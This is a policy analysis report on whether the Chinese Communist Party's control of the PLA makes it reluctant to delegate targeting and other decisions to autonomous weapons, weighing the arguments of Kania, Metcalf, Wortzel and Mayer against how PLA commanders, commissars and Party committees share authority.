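# Does Communist Party control make China's military reluctant to delegate decisions to autonomous systems?

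## The Party's army and the kinds of decision a machine can take

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has about two million people in ground, naval, air and rocket forces, with separate branches for space, cyber and information work. It serves the Chinese Communist Party ("the Party") rather than the Chinese state. Since 2017 the Party's leaders have pressed it to prepare for wars in which artificial intelligence (AI) is central to sensing, deciding and fighting. But some analysts argue that the Party, anxious about its hold on the army, will be reluctant to let machines make decisions that people now make, because it keeps its hold through those people. This report calls that the Party-control argument. Its strength depends on what the Party's hold consists of and which decisions are in question.

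### An army that belongs to a party

The PLA pledges allegiance to the Party, whereas armies in liberal democracies owe theirs, at least nominally, to a constitution. Most PLA officers are Party members, and officers held 39 of the 204 seats on the central committee that the Party elected in 2017 (Li, 2022, *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army*). The army's first job is therefore to secure the Party's rule. According to Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'*, this is still the case, although the army now also pursues Chinese interests abroad. It defended the Party's rule most notoriously in 1989, when it crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square.

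The army formally answers to the national legislature as well as the Party, through a state military commission that dates from 1982. But that commission has the same leaders as the Party's own, and the Party's commission has authority over military policy, according to the Library of Congress' *Central Military Commission*. Anyone in China who proposes to "nationalise" the army, so that it would serve whichever party governed, risks being accused of subversion, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military*. A 2015 article in PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, blamed the fall of the Soviet regime on its party's giving up control of the military, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, has repeatedly drawn the same lesson. The Party also requires soldiers to study Xi's ideological thought, which takes up 20 to 40 per cent of their working hours, depending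 on the post, according to Wirth.

The Party controls the PLA through a few institutions. The highest is the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, which Xi chairs. It had seven members after a reorganization in 2017, but purges have since reduced it to Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman, not the commission as a group, has final authority over military affairs. China's 1982 constitution endorsed this rule, but it had little effect under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. The Party added it to its own constitution in October 2017. Major PLA organizations must now report all important matters to the chairman and leave all important issues for him to decide.

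Each unit from the regiment upward has a political commissar, who serves as the Party's officer. According to The Strategist's *How China commands its 'people's army'*, the commissar has the same grade as the commander, can co-sign orders, and is jointly responsible with the commander for the unit's work. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, a group of senior Party members that makes the unit's major decisions collectively. The way orders pass through this arrangement is more complicated in practice, but the Party designed it to supervise people. A commissar can co-sign a colonel's order and a committee can hold the colonel to account afterwards, but neither has an obvious way to do the same with a missile's choice of target.

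### From mechanization to intelligentization

Chinese military writing divides modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means equipping the force with armoured vehicles and other powered machines. Informatization adds computers and networks, which support precision weapons, operations in space and cyberspace, and sensors that give commanders a shared picture of the battle. Intelligentization adds AI, and intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for the kind of war that is supposed to result.

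The middle stage already raises the question of control. Wirth points out that modern joint operations require technology that lets commanders at every level decide quickly, and that this technology also gives the Party leadership more control over faster, more dispersed operations. The PLA's Information Support Force, created in 2024, runs command networks through which the Central Military Commission can direct operations down to the tactical level. The same network can be used to help a local commander decide faster or to move the decision to Beijing.

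China officially adopted the third stage gradually. A 2015 defence white paper described weapons as becoming long-range, precise, stealthy, unmanned and "intelligent", but did not yet name the coming form of war. In October 2017, at the 19th Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. In the same speech he set 2020 as the date for basic mechanization and for progress on informatization, so he was asking for the third stage before the army had finished the first. The State Council Information Office published the next white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, on 24 July 2019. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates it as saying that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon". Analysts at NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, read that phrase as a sign that Beijing saw a new form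 of war coming. China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 then directed the military to develop all three stages together, and faster. The longer-term goals are to complete modernization by 2035 and to have a "world-class military" by 2049.

None of this amounts to a doctrine. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, noted that the PLA had published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that its definitions of the term were deliberately vague. A year later, Wirth found that the latest official strategy documents still described the expected war as "informationised". The newest statements go a little further. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* (October 2026; roughly, "Military rules come before algorithms") said that the first signs of intelligentized war were appearing. It also warned that a technical lead does not produce fighting power by itself, since muskets,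 tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only through the organization, tactics and command that developed around them.

Xi most recently addressed both military AI and Party control at a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of an intelligent military system, and he insisted on the Party's absolute leadership over the armed forces, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). His statements refute the simpler claim that the Party is wary of military AI in general. They are still compatible with the Party-control argument, because a leader can want intelligent weapons and also want a person to approve what they do.

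### Advice, action and the loop

People discussing military AI often confuse decision-support systems with autonomous weapons. A decision-support system analyses a situation or proposes options and leaves the choice to a person. For example, software might rank three possible landing sites for a general's staff. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. An example is a drone that circles over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then dives on it. Whether a person or a machine acts is a poor guide to how much is at stake. The landing-site software may shape a whole invasion, even though a general signs the plan, while the drone's choice concerns one radar.

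A separate scale describes how closely people supervise the machine. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when an operator watches a drone's video feed and authorizes every strike. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can interrupt it. For example, a ship's defences may shoot at incoming missiles automatically while an officer watches, ready to switch them off. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the action once it is under way, as when a drone flies beyond radio range and picks its own target. A weapon in either of the last two situations counts as autonomous, though having a supervising officer may greatly affect what happens when the weapon makes a mistake.

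The PLA's own writers use the same scale. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, a November 2026 article in China Military Online on how combat systems become intelligentized, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng describe a progression from step-by-step human approval to supervision and intervention, and perhaps eventually to a human out of the loop. They argue that the old hierarchy, in which information goes up and orders come down, is too slow for this kind of war. Commanders should instead concentrate on writing rules in advance for when to engage, how far each unit's authority extends and how units work together. Within those rules, many small "micro-decision centres" could sense, judge and act by themselves, while people would become the designers of the rules and the final arbiters. The writers also want safeguards, including points at which a person must review a decision and an automatic handover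 to human judgement whenever the system's confidence is low. The article is an essay in the army's newspaper and does not commit the PLA to anything, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody in uniform may contemplate machines acting alone.

It also complicates the word "delegation", which ordinarily means giving a subordinate authority to decide without seeking approval first. A machine that follows preset rules acts without seeking approval, but whoever wrote the rules has already made part of the decision, perhaps months earlier and far from the fighting. How large a part depends on the kind of decision.

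### What delegation would hand over

Navigation is easy for the Party's army to delegate to machines. A missile that corrects its course in flight chooses among alternatives many times a second, and commissars never had to approve those choices. Bresnick reports that the PLA is acquiring AI for navigation and target recognition, and is reportedly working on neural networks that can guide missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles. A military can automate all of this without taking authority away from anyone the Party relies on. The risks are technical, since a missile that gets lost may hit the wrong target.

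Target recognition is a judgement of fact, such as whether a radar contact is a destroyer or a ferry. If a machine makes that judgement, an officer still formally decides whether to attack. In practice, the officer depends on the machine's label and, with forty contacts on the screen and two minutes to deal with them, may do little more than accept it. A military can therefore keep a human in the loop in good faith and still have moved much of the decision into software.

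Delegating permission to fire means delegating authority in the strict sense, because somebody in the chain of command holds the power to open fire, usually on conditions set higher up. If a weapon may fire without human approval, a person whom the Party appointed and could punish no longer makes that decision. But the conditions can be tight or loose. A ship's defences that may shoot only at missiles already heading for the ship have a narrow permission, in a situation where almost any captain would give the same order. A drone that may attack any military vehicle in a province has something much closer to a commander's discretion. Both count as delegating the decision to fire, so that description alone reveals very little about how much discretion the PLA has given a machine.

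Planning a campaign means choosing objectives, assigning forces and setting the order of operations over days or weeks. The machine used for this is likely to be a decision-support system, with commanders and Party committees keeping the formal authority to adopt a plan. The worry is that a plan may be so intricate that the people who approve it cannot tell why it takes one course over another, so their formal approval would involve little judgement. The Party-control argument is harder to apply here than it first looks, because commissars would still sign off on plans drafted by software. It is an open question whether the Party would object to this arrangement.

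The decision to start or end a war is political, and in China it belongs to the top leadership, where the chairman has the last word on military affairs. Delegating it outright would mean letting a machine open hostilities or accept a ceasefire on its own authority. In principle, this kind of decision can be separated from lesser ones. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a PLA Daily article of 3 December on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, says that algorithms calculate quickly, recognize patterns and process masses of information, while people grasp the nature of a war, make value judgements and bear the final responsibility. Under that division, navigation plainly falls to the machine and the decision to go to war or end one falls to people. Permission to fire falls on both sides, because it can require both a fast calculation and a judgement about whether the target is worth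 the consequences.

However, a decision about a single target may also start a war that the chairman has not chosen, for example if an unmanned boat fires on a foreign destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Sheng, Liang and Song themselves warn that highly autonomous offensive weapons could lower the threshold of conflict and make misjudgement more likely. A leadership that wanted to reserve only the question of war and peace for itself would therefore still have reason to care about who, or what, is allowed to fire the first shot.

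## What the argument claims and who makes it

The Party-control argument usually appears as a few sentences inside a longer study of Chinese military AI, where its steps are easy to miss. Written out, it runs:

1. The Party demands absolute control over the PLA.
2. It exercises this control through people, whom it can watch and punish.
3. An autonomous system acts at a point where no such person decides.
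4. Therefore the Party will withhold authority from autonomous systems.

### Facts and inferences

The Party openly demands absolute control of the military, and Xi repeated the demand in July 2026. There is also good evidence that it exercises this control through its choice of officers. Lee (2023), in *Overtaking on the Curve?*, notes that the Central Military Commission directly appoints senior officers, and that these appointments correlate somewhat over time with personal ties to its chairman. Lee cautiously concludes only that the Party's priorities and its top leader's views govern the PLA's use of AI "at least nominally".

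It is less clear that the Party must rely on people. The command networks that let Beijing direct small units also let it monitor machines at least as easily as it can monitor officers.

Whether an autonomous system escapes the control of people the Party supervises depends on what counts as the decision. Suppose a colonel launches a drone to find and attack radars in an area for two hours, and it attacks one after ninety minutes. Nobody approved that particular attack, but the colonel chose the area and the time, a general may have approved the rules for using such drones, and engineers decided what the software would treat as a radar. The Party can punish any of them afterwards. But no officer was in a position to hold fire in the ninetieth minute because Beijing had just opened talks. That loss matters more when the drone has more freedom to choose targets.

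The conclusion is a forecast that requires two assumptions beyond the argument's first three steps. The first is that the Party cannot control a machine well enough by other means, such as testing it, confining it to an area, recording what it does and shutting it off by radio. The second is that the Party would rather give up the machine's military advantages than do without the officer. Neither assumption is obvious. Officers can refuse orders, leak plans and take bribes, and if a machine is easier to control than the officer it replaces, the Party's desire for control is a reason to use the machine. The Party can also delegate some decisions and keep others. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, PLA Daily's articles on autonomy describe commanders who delegate within limits and keep the authority to intervene.

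### Unwilling, slow or centralizing

Writers who connect Party control with military AI make at least three different claims, which readers often confuse. Some expect the PLA to be unwilling to delegate decisions to machines. Others think its command structure makes it slow at using AI, even if it is willing. A third group expects it to automate in order to centralize command.

If the PLA is unwilling to delegate, a squadron of armed unmanned boats in the Taiwan Strait would have to wait for an officer's approval before firing, even if the boats could choose their own targets. If it is willing but slow, the commander and the commissar might take twenty minutes to agree to let the boats fire, and the target would get away. If it is centralizing, the boats would fire under rules set in Beijing, and the local commander would have no say.

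An unwilling PLA and a slow one may look alike to an outside observer, since in both cases the boats do not fire. But a slow PLA could streamline its committees or have them grant permission in advance, and would presumably be glad to, whereas an unwilling PLA would do neither. A centralizing PLA contradicts the conclusion of the Party-control argument, because it gives machines authority that officers used to have. But it does so out of the same desire for control, so the same facts about the Party can support opposite forecasts.

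### The case for reluctance

Elsa Kania made an early version of the reluctance claim in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military AI for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She observed that the PLA tends to concentrate authority at higher levels, especially over strategic capabilities such as missiles and cyber forces. She suggested that this habit could make its leaders reluctant to "delegate" to AI systems, for fear of losing control. She saw another political obstacle in the possibility that the Party might come to regard some uses of AI as a challenge to its authority. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had recently shut down two chatbots after they called the Party "corrupt and incompetent". A chatbot insulting the Party and a drone attacking the wrong target are different problems, but both involve a machine doing something that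 no Party member approved.

In a later study for the Brookings Institution, *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) wrote more plainly that Chinese leaders have historically prized centralized control over the military and may therefore be reluctant to give up control to individual humans, "let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". Her sentence covers nearly the whole argument, but with "may" where the numbered version has "will". Her source is a 2018 article by Wang Zhaobing and Chang Sheng about shaping the "political attributes" of military AI, published in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, so at least one Chinese publication had openly treated military AI as a political matter.

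The rest of her discussion supports the argument much less. She expected the PLA to keep humans in the loop, or at least on it, in the near term, but her reasons were technical constraints and uncertainties. She found Chinese military scholars fairly pragmatic about how much human involvement to keep. She saw no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove people from decisions, and she thought operational needs might outweigh safety if a human in the loop became a liability. She was confident only about strategic decisions, including the use of nuclear weapons, where she wrote that it was "all but certain" that one human, Xi Jinping, would remain in the loop. This is to be expected under the chairman responsibility system, but the leaders of other nuclear states have similar reasons to keep the nuclear decision for themselves.

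### Control as military ethics

Mark Metcalf of the University of Virginia gives the reluctance claim its fullest treatment in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022). He observes that the PLA regards military ethics as a political subject. Its writings on ethics teach soldiers to follow the Party and rarely discuss ethics for its own sake. The Party therefore sees keeping the army under its control as an ethical requirement. Metcalf describes the PLA's main challenge with AI as "squaring the circle" because it wants the benefits of autonomous systems but must also give the Party the absolute control it demands.

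The operator of a lethal autonomous weapon must at some point hand control to the software, and Metcalf's boldest claim is that this is "unacceptable in current PLA doctrine". He cites no doctrinal text for this, and he acknowledges that the PLA has no publicly available policy on the ethics of military AI. A reader therefore cannot easily check whether PLA doctrine forbids the handover or just does not yet address it.

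His evidence comes from what he calls "a handful of PLA sources", which he translated himself:

- Wu and Qiao, writing in PLA Daily in 2020, warned that intelligent weapons could lower the threshold for war and drive the weaker side to terrorism. They also expected disputes over responsibility, since designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame for a weapon's mistake.
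- Liang and Hong debated unmanned warfare in the same newspaper in 2021. Liang expected unmanned systems to conduct nearly all combat eventually. Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire".
- Cai and colleagues, AI specialists at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, listed dangers in 2019 that ranged from leaks of personnel data to a superintelligence that enslaves humanity.
- Zhang and Yang, of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, concluded in 2021 that the best weapon systems for now combine human judgement with automation. All their references were to foreign publications.

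Metcalf also considers the position paper on military AI that China submitted to a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, but he finds that such documents reveal little about the PLA's actual views.

Metcalf warns that such texts must be read for what they imply. A PLA researcher who worries about accountability will typically summarize Western scholars who share that worry, rather than recommend a policy, because making policy is the Party's prerogative. Wu and Qiao want people to keep control of the technology, which Metcalf finds consistent with a desire for strict Party control of weapons. He interprets Zhang and Yang's preference for combining humans and machines in much the same way. But this consistency is weak evidence, because an army may want to control its weapons only to avoid hitting its own troops.

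Metcalf reports that none of his sources discussed the Party when they discussed the ethics of military AI, and this is the fact that fits his interpretation least well. He suggests that the Party's role may be implicit, but he also finds the silence conspicuous. Hong, who argued most strongly for human control, cited the law of war and the civilians killed by American drones, and neither reason is specific to the PLA.

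PLA authors' habit of writing indirectly does not explain their silence about Party control very well. They avoid recommending policy because that is not their role, but praising the Party's absolute leadership is about the safest thing they can write. By Metcalf's own account, their other works on military ethics are full of such praise. If Party control were their main reason for keeping humans involved, at least some of them would probably mention it.

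In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, a larger sample that gives a similar impression. The dangers he reports are technical, legal or related to escalation, much like those that American writers discuss. But a survey of this kind can miss openly political treatments, such as the Study Times article that Kania cites.

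Metcalf ends by predicting that in the near term the PLA will use AI to improve its existing capabilities rather than field fully autonomous systems. But he has no doubt that it is researching autonomous weapons. He writes that, whatever China declares in public, it would be surprising if the PLA did not add them to its arsenal once it had solved the problem of control to its own satisfaction.

Even the most developed version of the reluctance claim describes the PLA as waiting for a solution, and Metcalf does not specify what that solution would look like. If engineers could solve the problem by making weapons predictable and easy to recall, the PLA is waiting for something any army would want. But if the problem is that no supervised person makes the decision, better engineering would not solve it, and the PLA would still have reason to refuse the weapons. The forecast fits the engineering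 interpretation more easily, and under that interpretation the Party's particular anxieties explain much less of the reluctance.

### A command structure too slow for its software

Larry Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel who served two tours as a military attaché in China, is more concerned with speed than with willingness to delegate. In *Defense Dossier* (2024), a journal of the American Foreign Policy Council, he wrote about the PLA's use of AI and argued that commanders are afraid to act before their commissars have approved, and that conflicts between the two can slow a decision or paralyse the leadership. In emailed comments that The Washington Times (2025) published on 8 January, he said that China's military hopes AI will improve its decisions and precision strikes, but that "implementation is spotty" and dual command "may hinder rapid AI decision making".

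AI might make an old problem worse. Suppose a headquarters needs sixty minutes to find a target, and the commander and commissar need another ten to agree on an attack. Their discussion takes up one seventh of the total time. If software cuts the search to one minute, the same discussion takes up ten elevenths of the total and becomes the main delay an enemy could exploit. This happens even if nobody refuses to use AI or becomes more suspicious of it.

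Wortzel thinks the PLA is eager to use autonomous systems. He finds "an aggressive push" toward them in its writings on operations and tactics, and toward AI-enabled "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. About a third of the articles in one 2024 issue of China Military Science, the PLA's leading strategy journal, explored AI-controlled kill chains. He contrasts this with China's restraint over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Wortzel considers the promise hollow, partly because it doesn't cover conventional war.

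If he is right, the PLA reserves the most serious decision for people and is pressing ahead with machines elsewhere, which a general reluctance to delegate would not produce. But journal articles are evidence only of interest, and many of these analysed what American forces were doing. They do not establish that any Chinese commander is allowed to let a machine fire on its own.

The claim about slowness also has gaps. Wortzel cites one of his earlier papers for the effect of commissars on decisions, and he gives no case in which a commissar delayed a decision that software had prepared. The PLA may also be slow for reasons that have little to do with the Party. Chen Yanbiao, a Chinese scholar whom Wortzel quotes, called PLA forces "somewhat backward" compared with American ones in building the networks that modern command requires. Wortzel takes the remark as a sign of deeper institutional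 problems, but poor networks would slow an army even without commissars.

He also assumes that AI systems will increasingly require responses that are both rapid and decentralized. They may well require speed, but the need for decentralization depends on communications, since a distant headquarters with good software and an intact network might react faster than a captain on the spot. An army that found its commanders and commissars too slow could therefore try to bypass them instead of giving them more freedom.

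### Automation from the top down

Kania had already raised this possibility in 2017, a few lines from her remarks on reluctance. She noted that PLA commanders were using information technology for "skip-echelon command", in which a senior officer bypasses intermediate levels and directs a small unit or even a weapon system. She connected the practice with distrust of subordinates. AI could appeal to the PLA as a way around such personnel problems. Leaders who distrusted people might think a machine more reliable, and a preference for centralized decisions might lead them to rely more on AI than on human judgement.

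She also quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who predicted that authoritarian regimes "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weakness in the machine. She was more cautious herself, writing that the PLA was probably concerned about controllability but might prove less averse to taking humans out of the loop to gain an advantage. She thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon and that it was too early for a clear conclusion. Her 2017 study therefore supports both sides of the dispute. Her 2020 study found no clear evidence that the PLA differed from other militaries in this respect, but it did not settle the dispute.

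Some later papers emphasize the Chinese military's reliance on automation. Wortzel's *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024) expects soldiers, commissars and senior leaders to follow central orders and depend increasingly on automated decision-making. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) identifies dependence on AI as the weakness, rather than reluctance to use it.

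Peyton Mayer makes the centralizing claim most directly in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), a short article about the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University. According to Mayer, the textbook acknowledges a need for flexibility in operations but presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions rather than to delegate autonomy. Senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail, so it might become a tool for tighter Party control. Mayer calls this a paradox because the PLA would be adopting flexible systems and using them to reinforce its hierarchy, possibly making itself less agile.

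Mayer also describes Party leadership as a constraint on AI, but the constraint is on what the software may conclude. Because the textbook treats intelligentization as inseparable from the Party's guidance, Mayer infers that Chinese military AI will have to be politically reliable. Developers might build ideological filters into its training data, operating limits or outputs. Such a system could give bad advice, for instance by omitting evidence that the people of a captured city would resist. That would not necessarily lead the PLA to delegate less to it. If anything, the Party would have less need for an officer to supervise the software once it was satisfied that the software was politically reliable.

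The evidence for these claims is thin. To support the claim about centralized decisions, Mayer cites Taylor Fravel, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, rather than a passage in the textbook. The claim about ideological filters is inferred from general statements about Party leadership, not from anything a Chinese developer is reported to have built. Mayer also leaves open whether authoritarian control makes command less adaptable or encourages the PLA to adopt AI to centralize authority.

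The centralizing claim, however, shows a problem with treating "the Party" as a single supervisor. If the boats in the Taiwan Strait fired under rules from Beijing, the chairman and his staff might lose little control over them. The local commander would lose authority, and so would the commissar and the Party committee, through whom the Party is supposed to control the military.

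## How an order passes through commanders, commissars and Party committees

A commander, a commissar and a Party committee take part in a decision at different points, mostly long before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon would displace only some of them. To see which, suppose a headquarters orders a coastal missile brigade to defend a port.

### From draft to order

The brigade's staff officers draft a plan, including where the launchers go and when they may fire. The Party committee reviews it, the commissar approves it on the Party's behalf, and the commander gives final approval, according to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army paper. In an American brigade, the commander would approve the staff's plan without a committee reviewing it first.

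A smaller standing committee reviews the plan, since full Party committees tend to meet only twice a year. USCC (2022), a study of PLA personnel written for a US congressional commission, reports that the standing committee can include the commander, the commissar, their deputies, the chief of staff and the officer in charge of Party discipline. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander its deputy secretary. Each member has one vote, and the committee's decision then goes to the next level up for approval. The port's defenders therefore need the consent of two levels of command before their plan is final.

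Only "major issues" have to go through this procedure. Naval Gazing (2024), a blog on naval affairs, notes that there is little public guidance on what makes an issue major, or on what happens when officers disagree about whether to hold a vote. An outsider cannot tell, for example, whether changing an air-defence system's settings would require a vote.

It is also unclear how much a commissar can block alone. USCC reports that in peacetime the commissar can override the commander on training and operations, for instance because of bad weather or faulty equipment. But its example is an air regiment whose Party committee cancelled an exercise in 2015 over safety concerns, which is better evidence of the committee's power than of the commissar's. In *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, Yuhan Lim (2026) writes that there seems to be no clear way to settle a disagreement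 between these formal equals. Some scholars Lim cites believe the commissar is weaker, because commanders and their subordinates outnumber political officers on the committee. USCC thinks a committee would be unlikely to reject a commander's plan unless it clashed with a political objective. However, a commander who expects the committee to object may never propose the plan, and a record of votes would not show this.

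Jaehwan Lim's *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, a study of Xi's military reforms, emphasizes that commissars are professional soldiers, so the PLA has no parallel Party apparatus that watches the military and blocks it when necessary. Many commissars began as junior officers on the command track. In a 1988 skirmish with Vietnam, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain and directed the fighting. But a commissar also reports on the commander's loyalty through a separate chain of political officers.

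Once the committee has voted, the commander carries out the military part of the decision and the commissar carries out the political work. Their joint responsibility can make it hard to blame any one person. Chen Jinping, writing in a Taiwanese military journal in 2004, quotes a Chinese complaint from 1989 that under this system those who decide do not answer for the decision and those who answer for it do not decide. Erickson (2009) also finds that collective leadership can make responsibilities difficult to divide, though he credits the system with avoiding rash decisions. With an autonomous weapon, engineers would also share this responsibility, which is already hard to divide.

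The brigade could keep nearly all of this procedure if its launchers were autonomous. The staff would still draft the plan, the committee would vote on it, and both leaders would approve it. But no officer would then consider a particular target and order the shot.

That step can have political content. Naval Gazing describes a warship's commissar as standing ready in combat to advise the captain and remind him of the Party's main objectives. In *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the Chinese navy co-produced, a captain is deciding whether to sail farther out to sea or wait for marines who have lost contact. The commissar takes him aside to stress the political importance of protecting the civilians on board. Yuhan Lim interprets the scene as the navy's ideal, in which the commissar advises tactfully and the captain remains responsible. If a weapon selects its own target, the captain and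 commissar have no time to discuss that target.

### Acting first and reporting afterwards

The PLA's 2003 political work regulations, as Chen describes them, require major issues to go to the Party committee first, but in an emergency they let a unit's leaders act on the spot without a vote, provided that they report afterwards and submit to inspection. *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* adds that either the commander or the commissar may use this exception. In 2022, the deputy commissar of a submarine flotilla applied the same principle to boats that cannot safely transmit, writing that they must report promptly after dealing with the situation, according to China Brief's *Trust, Confidence, and Competency in PLA Navy Submarine Command*.

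USCC calls the definition of an emergency "nebulous", which gives a commander room to act but also makes acting risky, because the Party committee may later decide that there was no emergency. In a 2021 paper, Eli Mitchell argues that fear of the Party's disapproval makes commanders hesitate in urgent situations. By contrast, a 2024 thesis by Eric Hinckley reports that the PLA now lets the commanders of surface-to-air missile batteries engage targets without waiting for a launch order from above. Both papers appear in CASI's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, a digest of work by officers studying at the US Air Force's Air University. Neither paper is strong evidence of what Chinese officers would do under fire, but Hinckley describes an actual change in who may shoot.

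In wartime, the standing committee is supposed to be even less involved. According to USCC, the commander in theory carries out plans that committees at the same or a higher level approved in peacetime, and has considerable freedom to choose tactics. Since the commander sits on the committee, the plan is probably largely his own. USCC acknowledges that this is speculative because the PLA has not fought a major war for over forty years.

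The emergency exception shows that the Party does not insist on approving every shot, but it gives authority to a person who must explain his decision later. A machine can only produce a log of what its sensors detected and which rule it applied, though the log may be more accurate than a frightened officer's memory.

### A hundred seconds

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese destroyer detects a sea-skimming missile 28 km away, travelling at 280 metres a second. It will reach the ship in 100 seconds.

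The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the ship's interceptor flies three times as fast as the missile and must intercept it at least 6 km from the ship. The interceptor needs about 7 seconds to cover 6 km, and the missile travels 2 km in that time. The ship must therefore fire while the missile is still 8 km away, 71 seconds after detecting it. If the crew spends 20 seconds confirming that the contact is real, 51 seconds remain. No committee can meet in that time, and even a short argument between the captain and the commissar would use up much of it.

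The navy could prepare for this in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | Before the attack | During the 100 seconds | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain decides and reports later | The committee makes no specific decision | The captain judges the threat and fires | The captain justifies the shot to the committee |
| The committee approves firing rules | The committee votes on the conditions for firing | The captain checks the conditions and fires | The captain answers for applying the rules, and the committee for approving them |
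| The system fires within the rules | The committee votes on the conditions and on who may switch the system on | The system checks the conditions and fires unless the captain stops it | The captain answers for switching it on, the committee for the rules, and engineers for any faults |

The first arrangement is the emergency exception, and the second resembles what USCC describes for wartime. The committee's rule might let the captain fire at anything that approaches the ship below 100 metres and faster than 200 metres a second without identifying itself. The captain then has little to decide except whether the contact meets those conditions.

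The third arrangement uses the same rule and vote, but puts the captain on the loop rather than in the loop. If the rule is precise and fits the situation, the Party gains more control by moving from the first arrangement to the second than it loses by moving from the second to the third. The captain had the most discretion when he acted alone under the emergency exception, with no machine involved.

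Under the third arrangement, once the conditions are met, the captain can hold fire only if he intervenes in time. Whether the Party should regret this depends on what it fears, because a captain who holds fire may have lost his nerve or may have noticed something that makes firing a terrible mistake.

### Control exercised in advance

The Party can therefore exercise authority through the rules and settings it approves beforehand, as well as through a person present when the weapon fires. Collective decision-making takes time, but it can happen before the fighting starts, so it does not by itself rule out automation.

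Jaehwan Lim's study supports this reasoning, although it concerns officers rather than machines. Lim uses principal-agent theory, which examines how someone who delegates a task can control whoever carries it out. In this theory, leaders can keep control after they delegate, most simply by limiting what the agent may do and prescribing how it must behave. Both methods suit software. A committee could, for instance, bar a weapon from firing outside a certain area or make it switch off after two hours. Lim also argues that the Party is poor at monitoring the PLA after delegating, partly because the military investigates its own misconduct in secret. If so, limits set in advance should be especially valuable to the Party.

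However, a committee can control a weapon through its settings only if the members understand those settings. Chinese military media often report on political officers who lack operational skills. In a 2018 air force exercise, according to USCC, the political officer of an airborne battalion took over after the commander's simulated death but failed to act decisively or restore the chain of command, and the battalion failed its mission. An officer like that might approve a table of radar thresholds without knowing which aircraft it would expose to attack. Whoever drew up the table would then be making the real decision, even though the committee had voted on it.

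The Party has also often preferred to have people present. The navy sent senior officers on long submarine voyages, often to form a temporary Party committee at sea. Around 2010, one flotilla put at least three officers from its headquarters on every boat making such a voyage. An unmanned submarine could not carry a committee, so this practice is some of the better evidence for the Party-control argument. The navy banned these extra commanders in 2018, partly because it could not supply one to every boat in wartime, but China Brief doubts that the practice has disappeared. On land and at sea, the Party may still want more of its officers near the fighting. Jamestown Foundation's *CMC Reshapes PLA Political Work System* predicts that rules on political officers issued in July 2025 will place more of them in frontline operations, where they could also take over if a commander were killed.

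### When there is time to ask

A strike that opens a war is different because the planners choose when to attack. If the PLA planned to begin a campaign by destroying an air base, a meeting that took a whole afternoon would do almost no harm. The decision would also go far above any brigade's committee, to the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Letting a machine make this decision would save little time, and the chairman could no longer cancel the attack at the last minute. Once the chairman has approved the strike, software could still steer the missiles and identify the runway.

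Yuhan Lim similarly contrasts a company commander's order to seize a hill with a fleet commander's decision to send a carrier group into an adversary's waters, which needs far more political input. Some Chinese writers also propose dividing authority between people and machines by level of command. This division works well as long as no decision is both urgent and politically serious.

After shooting at the missile, the destroyer's captain has to decide whether to attack the aircraft that launched it, which may be about to launch another. Destroying a missile in flight kills nobody, but destroying the aircraft could kill its crew and start a war. A committee could let the system shoot down missiles automatically and leave decisions about attacking aircraft to a person, but the ship might then be hit while that person tried to reach Beijing.

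### What the rules leave out

Defenders of the Party-control argument can reply that rules written in advance miss unforeseen cases, which may be the most politically sensitive ones. For example, during a tense week a foreign fighter might fly low towards the destroyer at 280 metres a second, with its transponder off, to intimidate the crew. It would meet every condition of the rule. The captain might know that the same pilot did this the day before and turned away, but the system would shoot the pilot down unless someone had written an exception or the captain stopped it.

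A better rule would use more information, such as the object's size on radar, but political intentions would still change, and part of a commissar's job is to tell the commander what they are now. USCC says political officers help control escalation, though it infers this largely from their general duties rather than from records of what they did in a crisis.

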